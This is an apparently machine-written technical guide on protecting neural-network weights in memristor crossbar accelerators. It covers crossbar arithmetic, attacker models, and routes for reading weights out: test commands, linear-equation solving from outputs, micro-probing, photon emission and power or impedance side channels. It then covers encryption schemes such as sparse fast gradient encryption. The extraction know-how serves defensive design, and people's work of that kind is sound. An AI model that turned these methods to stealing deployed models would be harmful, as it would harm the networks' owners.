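# Protecting neural network weights stored in memristor crossbars

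## How a memristor crossbar stores and multiplies weights

A memristor is an electronic device with two terminals. A circuit can set its conductance, which is how easily current flows through it, to a chosen value, and the device keeps that value when the power goes off. Chip designers arrange memristors in a grid, called a crossbar, and use it to multiply a list of inputs by a large table of fixed numbers. This operation makes up most of the computation in running a neural network. The fixed numbers are the network's weights, which it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and knows the network's structure can run the network.

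A conventional computer stores weights in memory and moves them to a processor to use them, which takes time and energy. In analogue in-memory computing, the array that stores the weights also does the multiplying, using voltages and currents instead of digital arithmetic, so the weights don't have to move. This saves energy, which makes the technique suitable for sensors, wearables and other small devices, but a network's owner often has little control over who handles them. *Review of Security Techniques for Memristor Computing Systems* (Zou, Du and Kvatinsky, 2022) gives two reasons to protect the weights on such devices: training a network can cost more than a million US dollars, and a trained network may leak confidential information from its training data. Protection is awkward because the crossbar stores the weights in the same physical form it uses to compute.

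### Multiplying with Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws

The two main kinds of memristor in these crossbars are resistive RAM (RRAM or ReRAM) and phase-change memory. A resistive RAM cell is a thin layer of oxide between two electrodes, and a voltage pulse creates or partly dissolves a conducting path through the oxide. In phase-change memory, a current pulse heats a patch of material and switches it between a crystalline state that conducts well and a disordered state that conducts badly. RRAM-Info's *Tetramem*, a trade site's page on the American chip company TetraMem, describes a resistive device with hafnium oxide and aluminium oxide between a tantalum/titanium electrode and a platinum one. The device sits in a hole 240 nanometres across, above the chip's ordinary transistors. Reading a cell takes a smaller voltage than writing it, so a circuit can read the same conductance many times.

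In a crossbar, horizontal wires (rows, or wordlines) cross vertical wires (columns, or bitlines), and a memristor joins the two wires at each crossing. Many designs add a transistor at every crossing to switch that cell in or out, an arrangement called 1T1R (one transistor, one resistor).

To multiply, the chip puts a voltage V_i on each row i. By Ohm's law, the memristor where row i meets column j then passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage, c_ij V_i. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that flow into the same wire add up. So long as the readout circuit holds the column at zero volts, the current that leaves column j is

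I_j = Σ_i c_ij V_i

which is one entry in the product of a vector (the voltages) and a matrix (the conductances). Each column produces its own entry from the same row voltages.

Digital circuitry surrounds this analogue core. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Security of Memristor Computing System Through Secure Weight Mapping*, describe the usual sequence. A digital-to-analogue converter turns each input number into a voltage on its row, the column currents build up as described above, and an analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) turns each column's current back into a number. Digital logic finishes the calculation, and the result becomes an input to the network's next layer.

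A fully connected layer, in which every input affects every output, already has the form of a matrix. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and designers fit it to the crossbar by flattening each filter into one column. When a layer is too large for one array, the chip spreads it over several processing elements, each a group of crossbars with its converters and logic, and adds up their partial results.

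### Representing negative weights

Many of a network's weights are negative, but conductance cannot be, so a single conductance cannot represent them directly. The arrays on an experimental chip from SK hynix and TetraMem, for example, natively perform only unsigned multiplication, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*. Designers represent negative weights using either offset mapping or differential mapping, and the choice affects which protection schemes will fit the chip.

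Offset mapping adds a constant B to every weight, large enough that none remains below zero. The stored value is s_ij = w_ij + B. If x_i are the inputs, the column then gives

Σ_i s_ij x_i = Σ_i w_ij x_i + B Σ_i x_i

and the chip recovers the wanted result by subtracting B times the sum of the inputs. It can get that sum from a spare column whose cells all hold the value 1. The correction is the same for every column, so the chip works it out once for each set of inputs.

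For example, suppose a column represents three signed weights, −5, 4 and −1. A signed 4-bit number runs from −8 to 7, so adding an offset of 8 shifts the range to 0–15, and the column stores 3, 12 and 7. The inputs are 2, 1 and 3.

| Row | Signed weight | Stored value (weight + 8) | Input | Stored value × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 3 | −1 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
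| Total | | | 6 | 39 |

The raw result is 39. The inputs add up to 6, so the offset adds 8 × 6 = 48, and subtracting it gives 39 − 48 = −9. Multiplying the inputs by the signed weights directly gives the same answer, −10 + 4 − 3 = −9. If one unit of stored value is 10 microsiemens of conductance and one unit of input is a tenth of a volt, the column carries 39 microamperes.

Papers in this field often call the constant a "bias" and the method "bias-based mapping". This bias is different from the bias terms that a neural network learns in training. Offset mapping does not protect the weights by itself. Half the range is the natural choice of constant, so anyone who reads 3, 12 and 7 out of a 4-bit design can subtract 8 to recover the weights.

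Differential mapping gives each weight two memristors and takes the difference between their conductances:

y_j = Σ_i (c⁺_ij − c⁻_ij) x_i

The same column could store 0, 4 and 0 on its positive side and 5, 0 and 1 on its negative side. With inputs 2, 1 and 3, the positive side gives 4 and the negative side gives 13, so the result is again 4 − 13 = −9. In the version that Zou and colleagues use for their mapping schemes, the chip drives one device of each pair with a positive voltage and the other with a negative one. One current is subtracted from the other in the wire before the ADC, so the ADC receives the signed result and the chip needs no offset correction.

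Storing each weight as a pair of values requires extra devices. Two 3-bit values cover weights from −7 to 7, using six bits of storage where offset mapping uses four. Unlike a single cell, a pair can represent the same weight in several ways. For example, −5 can be stored as 0 and 5, 1 and 6, or 2 and 7. Someone who reads both cells still only has to subtract the second value from the first to recover the weight.

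### Splitting weights over cells and rows over time

Many memristors cannot reliably hold sixteen distinct values, although the column in the worked example assumed that they can. The review by Zou and colleagues distinguishes analogue memristors, which a circuit can in principle tune to any conductance between a lowest and a highest state, from digital ones, which have only a few discrete states. For digital memristors, designers split each weight into groups of bits and store each group in a separate crossbar.

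Suppose each cell holds two bits. In binary, the stored values 3, 12 and 7 are 0011, 1100 and 0111. One crossbar stores the upper halves, which are 0, 3 and 1 as numbers, and a second stores the lower halves, 3, 0 and 3, in the same positions. Both crossbars receive the inputs 2, 1 and 3. The first returns 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 and the second returns 6 + 0 + 9 = 15. An upper half counts four times as much as a lower one, so the chip shifts the first result left by two bits, which multiplies it by four, and adds the second to get 4 × 6 + 15 = 39. It then corrects for the offset as before.

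In general, with G crossbars and p_m bits in each cell, the column's result is

y_j = Σ_g (2^p_m)^(G−1−g) y_j^g

where the superscript in y_j^g marks the partial result from crossbar g, counted from 0 at the most significant end. Zou and colleagues simulated 8-bit weights on 1-bit cells, which takes eight crossbars. A full column of 256 weights then occupies 2,048 memristors under offset mapping and twice that under differential mapping.

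Memristors with more conductance levels reduce the need to split a weight across several cells. TetraMem said in a 2026 announcement that it had earlier demonstrated memristors with thousands of levels, or more than ten bits per cell, on a 65-nanometre process. The array's ADCs must still be able to distinguish the resulting currents, and device noise reduces the number of usable levels.

The ADC also limits how many rows the chip can switch on at once. In the simplest case, with 1-bit cells and inputs that are either on or off, 16 active rows can produce any total from 0 to 16, and a 5-bit converter can distinguish those 17 values. With 256 active rows there are 257 possible totals, which require nine bits. ADCs already use much of such a chip's area and power, and each extra bit doubles the number of levels the ADC must distinguish. Designers therefore activate the rows in batches and add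 the partial sums digitally. In the worked example, reading the first two rows together and then the third would give ADC outputs of 18 and 21, which again add up to 39.

Zou and colleagues simulated crossbars with 256 rows and about as many columns. They activated 16 rows at a time and gave each crossbar 16 ADCs for its columns to share. One pass over the array therefore takes 16 batches of rows, and in each batch every ADC converts about 16 columns in turn. The currents settle together, but conversion takes longer as the array grows, unless the designer adds ADCs or uses ones with finer resolution. This qualifies the common claim, repeated in the review, that a crossbar multiplies a vector by a matrix in a constant number of clock cycles.

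Besides reducing the demands on the ADC, activating cells in batches can let an array run many small filters at once. The SK hynix and TetraMem chip has blocks of 252 rows by 28 columns, and Tom's Hardware describes diagonal selection lines that activate 252 cells at a time across the 28 columns. That is nine cells per column, one for each weight in a 3 × 3 filter, so the array runs 28 independent filters side by side and wastes no cells.

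### What remains when the power goes off

Most digital accelerators hold their working weights in SRAM, which loses its data soon after the power is cut. The chip therefore has to reload the weights from flash or another permanent store at every start. That store can hold the weights in encrypted form, with the chip decrypting them as it loads them, so that only the encrypted copy remains when the device is off.

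A memristor crossbar does not need its weights reloaded after it has been switched off. *Leveraging In-Memory Compute Technology to Run AI at the Edge*, an interview with TetraMem by the design-software company Synopsys, presents this as a selling point, because the cells retain a network's weights for long periods without the constant refreshing that DRAM needs. A sensor can therefore switch itself off between measurements and resume at once. However, a switched-off chip also still contains the network in usable form for anyone who finds a way to read the conductances.

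A crossbar cannot compute correct results from weights encrypted with a standard cipher. If a designer encrypted 3, 12 and 7 this way and wrote the output into the cells, the column would still multiply and add, but the total would have no usable relation to 39. The chip must either decrypt the weights before it computes or store them under a transformation simple enough that it can undo the effect on the column's total without restoring the individual weights.

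### The hardware in late 2026

The largest announced chip of this kind is TetraMem's MLX300. RRAM-Info reported on 28 October 2026 that the company had taped out the design on a 12-nanometre process, meaning it had sent the finished layout for manufacture. The chip can store up to 64 million 4-bit parameters, about 32 megabytes, without external memory. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) gives the same capacity and lists the intended uses as audio, vision and small language models. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 2,700 times as many as the MLX300 can store. TetraMem's energy efficiency figure of 50 to 80 trillion operations per second per watt or more is a target, because a design is taped out before there is a chip to measure.

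TetraMem says it has manufactured its 22-nanometre MLX200 chip and completed initial tests, and it planned to ship evaluation kits in the second half of 2026. A separate compact 22-nanometre chip has 4 megabytes of crossbar memory, according to Synopsys, which is enough for about eight million 4-bit weights. Researchers ran a far smaller network, with about 36,000 parameters, on the SK hynix and TetraMem chip. The weights at risk today therefore belong mostly to small, specialised networks, such as those that detect a spoken keyword or clean up a microphone signal.

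Researchers can try a protection scheme on real cells through Weebit Nano's *Weebit Matrix™ IMC Research Program*, which supplies chips with a 32 × 32 crossbar of 1T1R cells. They can program the cells to multiple resistance levels and use them to multiply in place, and one version of the kit gives direct analogue access to the array. Each chip has 1,024 cells, one sixty-fourth as many as a 256 × 256 crossbar in the simulations. Users can connect several boards to make a larger array, but the terms allow only research and prototyping. At the launch on 5 November 2026, Weebit's chief executive, Coby Hanoch, said that technical challenges remain before a commercial in-memory-computing product can reach the market (Design & Reuse, *Weebit Nano launches Weebit Matrix™ In-Memory Compute Research Program*).

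## Establish what an attacker can read

A scheme that stops someone who removes the chip from a dead sensor may do nothing against a customer who owns a working one and can run it all day. A designer therefore has to decide which attacker to defend against before choosing a scheme. Published schemes are designed for different attackers, often with little discussion, so it helps to check each scheme's assumptions before comparing results.

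### Defining the attacker

Most papers classify attackers by what they can see. A white-box attacker can read the stored conductances. A black-box attacker sees only the chip's inputs, its outputs and physical side effects such as its power consumption. Some surveys define white-box access more broadly. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (Lillis, Cohen Hoffing and Burleson, 2023) also gives the white-box attacker the network's architecture and unrestricted use of the chip. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) defines white-box access as full knowledge of the system, including its source code. Both surveys also include a grey-box attacker, who has partial access.

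An attacker who can run a correctly working chip has a large advantage. Suppose someone has read out scrambled weights and is guessing the key that unscrambles them. Without a working chip, they have to run each candidate network on examples whose answers they already know and see whether its accuracy looks plausible. With a working chip, they can use it as an oracle, giving it the same input as the candidate network and rejecting any key that leads to a different answer. Researchers who attack locked digital circuits usually assume that the attacker has an unlocked chip to query.

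*New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) treats only the unauthorised user as an adversary. The owner of the network gives the buyer of the chip a key, and the attacker has the chip without the key. This fits a stolen military radio better than a consumer product, where an attacker can become an authorised user by paying the retail price. A cloud service charges for each query, so its owner has to regard every customer as a possible thief but can also count and limit the queries. The buyer of an edge device pays once for a chip with the network inside, and nobody can easily count their queries.

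The attacker may or may not know the network's structure, meaning the type, number and size of its layers. Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees*, assume an attacker who understands the accelerator but knows nothing about the network on it. A designer shouldn't count on the structure staying secret. *Side-channel attack analysis on in-memory computing architectures* (2022) reports simulations in which power traces from a 28-nanometre design were enough to reconstruct the whole architecture without prior knowledge of the network. Claburn (2024) reported in The Register that researchers had recovered hyperparameters, the settings that define a network's structure, from the electromagnetic emissions of Google's Edge TPU, a commercial product, though a digital one.

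### What the weights are worth

The obvious gain is a copy of the network, which a thief can put in counterfeit devices or sell to a competitor without collecting and labeling training data or paying for the training. Lillis and colleagues cite a forecast that training one model could cost as much as 500 million US dollars by 2030, but that applies to the largest models. The value of the small networks that fit on today's crossbars probably lies more in the data and expertise behind them. In military uses, such as telling friendly radio signals from hostile ones, the owner may worry more about an enemy learning how the classifier works than about the cost of training.

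Copying the conductances to a second analogue chip does not necessarily reproduce the network's performance. ADCs differ slightly from chip to chip because of manufacturing variation, and Huang and colleagues simulated a network retrained to suit one chip's ADC errors. They used VGG-8, an eight-layer image classifier, with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, on a 40-nanometre resistive RAM design. Accuracy was about 91% on the intended chip and 40–70% when they applied the same weights to others. Guessing would get 10%, so the copies still partly worked. They also concede that a thief could sell the weights as software, although the network might perform less well away from the chip it was fitted to.

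Stolen weights can also give clues about private training data. In a model inversion attack, the attacker repeatedly adjusts an input until the network responds to it as it would to a chosen class, such as one person's face. The result is a representative image of that class, not necessarily a copy of any training photograph. In *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks*, Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues (2026) ran this attack in simulation on networks whose neurons exchange brief pulses, using four datasets that included faces and hand gestures. Their method calculates how each change to the input affects the output, which is far easier when the attacker has the weights.

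The imprecision of memristors doesn't reliably blur these reconstructions. Random noise in the weights reduced the leakage, but shifting the level at which neurons fire increased it. By a standard measure of image similarity, the shift made the reconstructed images up to 51.8% more similar to the real ones than they were on the unperturbed memristor model. Device variation is therefore a poor substitute for deliberate protection, and a drop in a chip's accuracy doesn't mean that it leaks less.

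An attacker may also want to change the network's behaviour. With a copy of the weights, they can retrain the network to contain a backdoor, so that it acts normally except when a chosen trigger appears in the input. To use the backdoor, they must still write the altered weights into the victim's chip or slip a counterfeit into the supply chain. Lillis and colleagues name counterfeit components as the main supply-chain concern. Adversarial examples, inputs with small changes calculated to make the network confidently wrong, require no write access.

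### Reading through the chip's own circuits

The easiest way to read the weights would be through the chip's ordinary interfaces. In their review, Zou and colleagues note that commercial chips of this type come on boards with standard M.2 or PCIe connectors, and that the chips may also have general-purpose pins and an I2C port. Their examples all come from the American company Mythic, whose chips store weights in flash cells, but a memristor accelerator could use the same connectors. They infer that a thief could read the weights through these interfaces after the owner has switched the device off. They base this on earlier work on memristors as a computer's main memory, where researchers have long taken such theft seriously.

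Main memory returns its contents to whoever supplies an address, but an accelerator only has to return the network's outputs, so its designer can omit or disable any command that reports a conductance. This is a strong reason not to assume that an attacker who can read main memory can also read an accelerator's weights, but it holds only if the designer has closed every such path.

A memristor chip can almost always read single cells internally. To program a memristor accurately, the chip writes to it, reads back the conductance and corrects the error, a procedure called write-verify. The ordinary multiplying circuit can also read single cells. If one row receives an input of 1 and every other row receives 0, each column's total is the value it stores in that row. In the earlier example with stored values 3, 12 and 7, the inputs 0, 1 and 0 return 12. On the 256-row array that Zou and colleagues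 simulated, about 16 columns share each ADC, so reading every cell this way takes 256 × 16 = 4,096 rounds of conversion.

A designer can investigate this route without laboratory equipment by listing every command that can activate chosen rows and return raw ADC values, including those used for factory tests and recalibration, and finding out which still work on a shipped chip. Recalibration deserves particular attention because conductances drift and the owner may want to correct them in the field.

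If the interface is closed, the attacker can open the package and touch an internal wire with a fine needle, a technique called micro-probing. Huang and colleagues concede that the memory cells are probably too densely packed for this, since a needle on one could damage its neighbours, but they argue that the attacker would probe the digital output of the ADC instead. Multiplication works with a fairly coarse ADC, but write-verify needs a fine one, so a chip that uses the same converter for both exposes an accurate reading of each cell at a single point.

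During normal computation the ADC reports totals instead of single cells, but this gives limited protection because each total is a linear equation in the stored values. An attacker who knows the inputs can collect enough equations to solve for those values. In the same example, inputs of 2, 1 and 3 give 39. If inputs of 1, 1 and 0 give 15, and inputs of 1, 0 and 1 give 10, the only stored values that fit are 3, 12 and 7. If a chip activates 16 rows at a time, the attacker needs 16 independent input patterns for each batch of rows, and more in practice because of noise and rounding. The attacker controls the first layer's inputs directly, but has to calculate or observe the previous layer's outputs to know the inputs to a deeper layer.

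Huang and colleagues assumed an attacker who could read every cell accurately, so that they could test their defences against the worst case. They did not probe a chip. The review by Zou and colleagues cites this work in support of the white-box model, and correctly says that Huang and colleagues "claimed" probing was possible. These citations therefore support the white-box assumption with a plausible argument but no measurement.

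### Reading with microscopes, cameras and radio signals

An attacker could also try to examine the cells physically. *Security Assessment of Nonvolatile Memory Against Physical Probing* (Biswas, Khan and colleagues, EDFA Magazine, 2022) reviews the options for each type of memory. For phase-change memory, it suggests stripping the chip down to the active layer and measuring each cell's current with a conductive atomic force microscope, which drags a tiny electrical tip across the surface. For resistive RAM, it suggests using X-rays to find where the oxygen sits in the oxide, or using a camera to detect the faint infrared light that a conducting path gives off. These methods are mostly proposals. The article's electron-microscope images of two magnetic memory cells in opposite states show no obvious difference between them.

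Memory companies present this difficulty as an advantage. In *ReRAM Proves Resistant To Invasive Attacks* (2022), CrossBar said that an outside laboratory had stripped and imaged its resistive RAM to try to read the contents, and that the memory had shown "strong resistance". Stockhead's article for investors, *Weebit Nano eyes ReRAM edge as chip security race heats up*, says the conducting path is nearly impossible to image directly. Both sources have something to sell or promote, but their claims are consistent with the lack of published successes. An analogue weight should also be harder to read than a stored bit, because the attacker has to measure how well the path conducts as well as whether it exists. However, engineers once thought the contents of flash memory were unreachable, and researchers later retrieved them with an electron microscope.

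*A Method for Reverse Engineering Neural Network Parameters from Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (Read and colleagues, 2022) proposes reading weights from photon emission, using a sensitive camera to record light from a working circuit. Mir and colleagues credit the attack with 99% accuracy on weights in non-volatile cells and call it semi-invasive, which normally means that the attacker opens the package but doesn't touch the circuit. They give the result in one sentence and don't state the network, the crossbar size or whether the light came from a real chip, so it doesn't prove that 99% of a product's weights are readable. Even at that rate, an attacker would get about 655 weights wrong in a 256 × 256 array. The effect of these errors would depend on which bits were wrong, because a mistake in the top bit of a 4-bit weight changes it by 8 and one in the bottom bit changes it by 1.

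*Photon Emission Microscopy of HfO2 ReRAM Cells* (2021) describes cameras detecting light from hafnium oxide resistive RAM cells under voltages in both the set and reset directions, which are used to write to a cell. The experiment supports the physical basis of the attack but does not show whether a camera could read a stored weight at the lower read voltage, without disturbing the weight.

Impedance measurement has the best evidence from commercial parts and doesn't require opening the package. Impedance is a circuit's opposition to alternating current. Awal and Rahman (2025), in *DExiM*, measured it through the power supply network of commercial resistive, ferroelectric and magnetic memory chips (ReRAM, FRAM and MRAM). They used scattering parameters, which describe how much of a high-frequency signal a circuit reflects or passes on. They also built templates, reference measurements for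 known data that an attacker can compare with measurements of unknown data.

Awal and Rahman found statistically significant differences between data with different numbers of 1s, such as 0001 and 0111, and between data with the same number of 1s, such as 0011 and 0101. The second result matters because a count of 1s narrows down a 4-bit value but often doesn't identify it. Six different 4-bit values, for example, contain exactly two 1s. Statistical significance establishes that a difference exists, but not what share of unknown data an attacker would recover. Awal and Rahman also tested memory chips rather than accelerators. On an accelerator, the attacker would have to pick out the effect of single weights among thousands of cells on a shared supply, and would need a similar chip that they could program with known values to make the templates.

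### Has anyone read out a complete accelerator?

No one appears to have publicly demonstrated reading all the weights from a commercial memristor accelerator. Measurements on real silicon cover only parts of the problem: impedance differences in memory chips, light from individual cells, and the structure of networks on a digital product. *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* (2025) reports that 15 power recordings were enough to extract an encryption key from commercial magnetic memory.

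Complete recovery of weights has so far come from small or simulated targets. Goudzwaard (2025), in *Analog CiM Security Analysis*, recovered all 128 weights from a 32 × 4 resistive RAM crossbar design through its power consumption. TetraMem's MLX300 can hold half a million times as many. Sapui (2026), in *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, also recovered weights from analogue in-memory computing in simulation, and used real memory chips only for a different attack, which corrupts stored data. Mir and colleagues reached 100% recovery, but on a simulated digital design with SRAM cells.

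One can object that researchers assume white-box access too readily, because the cells are hard to touch and image, and a careful designer can close the electrical read path. *Side-channel attack analysis on in-memory computing architectures* acknowledges that in-memory computing chips may even help hide sensitive data, because they move it less and can limit access to memory. If reading the cells is impractical, scrambling the stored weights uses chip area and energy to stop an attack that nobody can carry out, while an attacker can query the chip instead.

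An edge device can spend years in an attacker's hands. Lillis and colleagues mention the reported capture of a US drone by Iran. Iran is said to have jammed the drone's sensors and fed it false GPS coordinates. An attacker can take a captured device to a laboratory with the weights still stored in it. If the owner has loaded the same unprotected weights into every unit, the attacker can ruin several chips while practising and needs to succeed only once. There have been so few commercial chips to attack that the lack of demonstrated attacks is weak evidence of safety.

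The reply is convincing for valuable weights that will stay in the field for years, since a designer can't change the hardware after someone publishes a better read-out method. It is less convincing for a small keyword detector, which a competitor could probably retrain for less than the cost of a probing campaign. In either case, a security assessment should list white-box access as an assumption about the future, alongside the evidence for each route.

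A defense designed for a white-box attacker may not stop a weaker one. For example, even a perfect scrambling scheme does not stop a customer from collecting the chip's correct answers and training an imitation on them. Huang and colleagues use separate defenses for cloning and for this kind of imitation. They fit the weights to one chip's ADCs to counter cloning, and add a circuit that shuffles the connections between layers to stop people without the key from collecting correct answers. The table below lists the main attackers and the protection needed against each.

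| Attacker | What they can do | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with a switched-off chip and no key | Read the conductances, if a physical or electrical route exists | Store the weights in a key-dependent form, and leave no readable key on the chip when the power is off |
| Thief who can switch the chip on but has no key | Query it, and use any test or calibration command left open | Make correct answers depend on the key, and lock the raw read-out commands |
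| Customer with a working chip who cannot read its cells | Collect correct answers and measure side effects such as power | Reduce leakage and limit what the outputs reveal; scrambling the stored weights is not enough |
| Customer with a working chip who can also read its cells | Test guessed keys against correct answers | Use a scheme whose key survives that comparison, and a different key for each chip |
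| Laboratory that can probe a running chip | Look for the key, or for weights decrypted for use | Avoid restoring the plain weights, shield the key's wiring and detect tampering |
| Insider at a manufacturer or supplier | Study the design, insert changes or sell counterfeits | Load the weights and key after manufacture, authenticate each chip, and do not rely on a secret design |
| Attacker who can write to the cells | Install a backdoor or damage the network | Lock the write path and check the stored weights for changes |

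## First option: encrypt the weights and decrypt them for use

The familiar way to protect stored data is to encrypt it with a standard cipher, such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and decrypt it when a program needs it. On a memristor chip, a thief who took a switched-off device without its key would be unable to read the weights. But a crossbar cannot compute with encrypted weights, so the chip has to write the decrypted weights into the cells before each use and put the encrypted ones back afterwards.

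Designers who use memristors as a computer's main memory face a milder version of this problem. *Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes two standard solutions. In bulk encryption, the device decrypts its whole memory when it wakes and encrypts it again when it shuts down. In incremental encryption, it decrypts only the data that a program touches, which is usually a small share of the total. Incremental encryption saves nothing for a neural network, because every input passes through all the layers and so uses all the weights.

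Rewriting the weights also takes time. Cai and colleagues assume 100.6 nanoseconds to write a resistive RAM cell and 416.2 nanoseconds for phase-change memory. VGG-16, an image classifier, has about 138 million weights. With one cell per weight, writing them one after another would take almost 14 seconds in resistive RAM and almost a minute in phase-change memory, so the device could no longer start instantly. In *SNNGX*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the generous assumption that a chip can rewrite 1,024 cells at once. That would cut the 14 seconds to about 14 milliseconds, not counting time for write-verify.

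### How soon rewriting wears out the cells

A memristor survives only a limited number of writes. Kopperberg, Wiefels and colleagues (2022), in *Endurance of 2 Mbit Based BEOL Integrated ReRAM*, tested this on a 28-nanometre chip by repeatedly switching about two million one-bit cells between low and high resistance. Failures rose steadily from about 250,000 cycles, and after 500,000 about ten cells in every million failed to return to high resistance. Faulty cells often recovered after a few more cycles, so errors become noticeable at roughly 500,000 cycles, but the memory does not stop working then.

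Suppose a chip decrypts its weights before every inference (one run of the network on one input) and encrypts them again afterwards. A one-bit cell whose plain and encrypted values differ then goes through one full cycle per inference. At one inference per second, the cell reaches 500,000 cycles in 5.8 days.

Other endurance figures are much higher. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes more than a million cycles as realistic for this kind of resistive RAM. Cai and colleagues give a typical range of one million to ten billion for non-volatile memories, and *Multiscale Co-Design Analysis of Energy, Latency, Area, and Accuracy* (2017) cites tantalum oxide cells that reached a trillion cycles. The table converts these figures into lifetimes, assuming one cycle per inference.

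| Endurance in cycles | Basis | 1 inference per second | 30 per second | 100 per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | Kopperberg and colleagues, two million cells | 5.8 days | 4.6 hours | 14 years |
| 1 million | Low end of the range in Cai and colleagues | 11.6 days | 9.3 hours | 27 years |
| 10 billion | High end of the same range | 317 years | 10.6 years | Over 1,000 years |
| 1 trillion | Tantalum oxide cells | Over 1,000 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 1,000 years |

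The first row is the safest basis for a design, because the best cells ever made are a poor guide to the weakest ones in an array of millions. Kopperberg and colleagues also had to distinguish only two states, and a cell that holds one of sixteen conductance levels has less room for error.

If a chip decrypts the weights once when it wakes and then stays on, its cells wear far more slowly, because the number of writes depends on how often the chip wakes rather than how often it computes. However, the decrypted weights stay in the crossbar for as long as the chip runs.

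### Encrypting the whole network with P3M

*P3M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is a full-encryption scheme for edge devices that run networks supplied by outside companies. It takes the key from a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a chip-specific value from manufacturing variation, in this case variation in the chip's memory. It encrypts each weight with XOR, which flips a bit wherever the matching key bit is 1. For example, the key 0110 turns 12 (1100 in binary) into 10 (1010), and applying the same key again restores 12.

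The encrypted network sits in off-chip memory. According to a review by Zou and colleagues, the chip copies the network into an embedded DRAM buffer, where modified read circuits perform the XOR, and then passes the decrypted weights to the computing units. Someone who copies the off-chip memory to another device cannot decrypt the weights there, because that device's PUF gives a different key. Li and colleagues report a negligible loss of performance. A follow-up, *Leveraging Memory PUFs and PIM-based encryption to secure edge deep learning systems* (2019), uses the same approach to protect private data that a device sends to the cloud.

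Cai and colleagues give two reasons why P3M does not carry over to memristor accelerators: it relies on embedded DRAM, and it still processes every weight. DRAM can be rewritten constantly and loses its contents when the power goes off. Memristor cells wear out with rewriting, and they would keep the decrypted weights without power, so P3M would protect the weights only until they reach the crossbar.

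### Choosing a few weights by their gradients

Cai and colleagues propose sparse fast gradient encryption, which greatly reduces the number of writes by altering only the weights that most affect the network's answers. They estimate that finding these weights by trial and error in VGG-16, testing groups of 1,000 weights on 50,000 pictures each time, would take about 399 days.

They use gradients instead. A weight's gradient measures how quickly the network's error rises or falls as that weight changes. Training uses gradients to reduce the error, and this method uses them to increase it. The owner does the following once, before loading the network onto the chip:

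1. Run the trained network on a set of labelled examples and add up each weight's gradient over all of them.
2. In each layer, select the N weights whose gradients are largest, ignoring the sign. In small layers, select no more than 0.1% of the weights.
3. Shift each selected weight by a fixed amount ε in the direction that increases the error. If g is the summed gradient, the weight w becomes w + ε · sign(g).
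4. Record the position and direction of every shift as the key.

To decrypt, the chip makes the opposite shifts. With ε = 0.1, a weight of 0.03 with a positive gradient is stored as 0.13, and the chip subtracts 0.1 before using it. The original paper uses this fixed shift, although the review by Zou and colleagues describes the method in terms of flipped sign bits. A journal version, *Enabling Secure NVM-Based in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption* (2020), adds variants for networks with low-precision weights and for different ways of mapping weights to the crossbar.

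Each entry in the key takes ⌈log₂ L⌉ + ⌈log₂ M⌉ + 1 bits, where L is the number of layers and M is the number of weights in the entry's layer. The first layer of ResNet-101, a 101-layer image classifier, has 9,408 weights, so each entry takes 7 + 14 + 1 = 22 bits. The 0.1% limit allows about ten entries for that layer. At 20 weights per layer, the owner encrypts roughly 2,000 of the network's 45 million weights.

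### What accuracy the thief is left with

Cai and colleagues tested the method in software on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the share of photographs for which the network's first answer was right. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

| Network | Most weights encrypted per layer | Shift ε | Accuracy when decrypted | Accuracy when stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
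| ResNet-18 | 20 | 0.2 | 69.75% | 0.704% |
| ResNet-50 | 30 | 0.1 | 76.13% | 0.438% |
| ResNet-101 | 20 | 0.1 | 77.38% | 0.144% |
| VGG-16 | 30 | 0.2 | 71.59% | 0.818% |

Deeper networks fail sooner because errors grow from layer to layer. For ResNet-101, going beyond about 15 weights per layer made little further difference.

A thief who runs the stolen weights unchanged therefore gets almost no use from them, even though nearly all of them are correct. The protection depends on the thief not knowing which weights are wrong, and Cai and colleagues concede that the encryption is easy to break once those positions are known. To see whether gradients would reveal the positions, they recalculated the gradients on the encrypted networks. In ResNet-101, the 1,000 weights with the largest gradients in each layer included on average only 14.3% of the altered weights. In VGG-16, they included 40.8%.

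Their statistical evidence is weaker. In one ResNet-18 layer, encryption barely changed the mean and spread of the weights. But it altered only 20 of about 147,000 weights, which could hardly change either measure even if the 20 were conspicuous. The shift was 0.2, almost six times the layer's standard deviation of about 0.034, so many altered weights would land among the layer's most extreme values, where a thief would look first.

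The attacker doesn't have to restore the exact values either. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) warns that an attacker can put the known weights into a network and retrain it to fill in the rest. Cai and colleagues did not test this attack. In *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (2022), the attacker replaces hidden weights with estimates, such as zero or the average. On a network for CIFAR-10, the owner had to hide more than 20% of the weights to make the attacker's advantage insignificant. By comparison, 20 weights per layer is less than 0.005% of the weights in ResNet-101.

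A thief could use even the unrepaired copy, which classifies almost nothing correctly, to create inputs that the working chip misclassifies. Adversarial examples built from the true weights of ResNet-101 cut the model's accuracy from 77.38% to 24.39%, and examples built from the encrypted weights still cut it to 60.49%.

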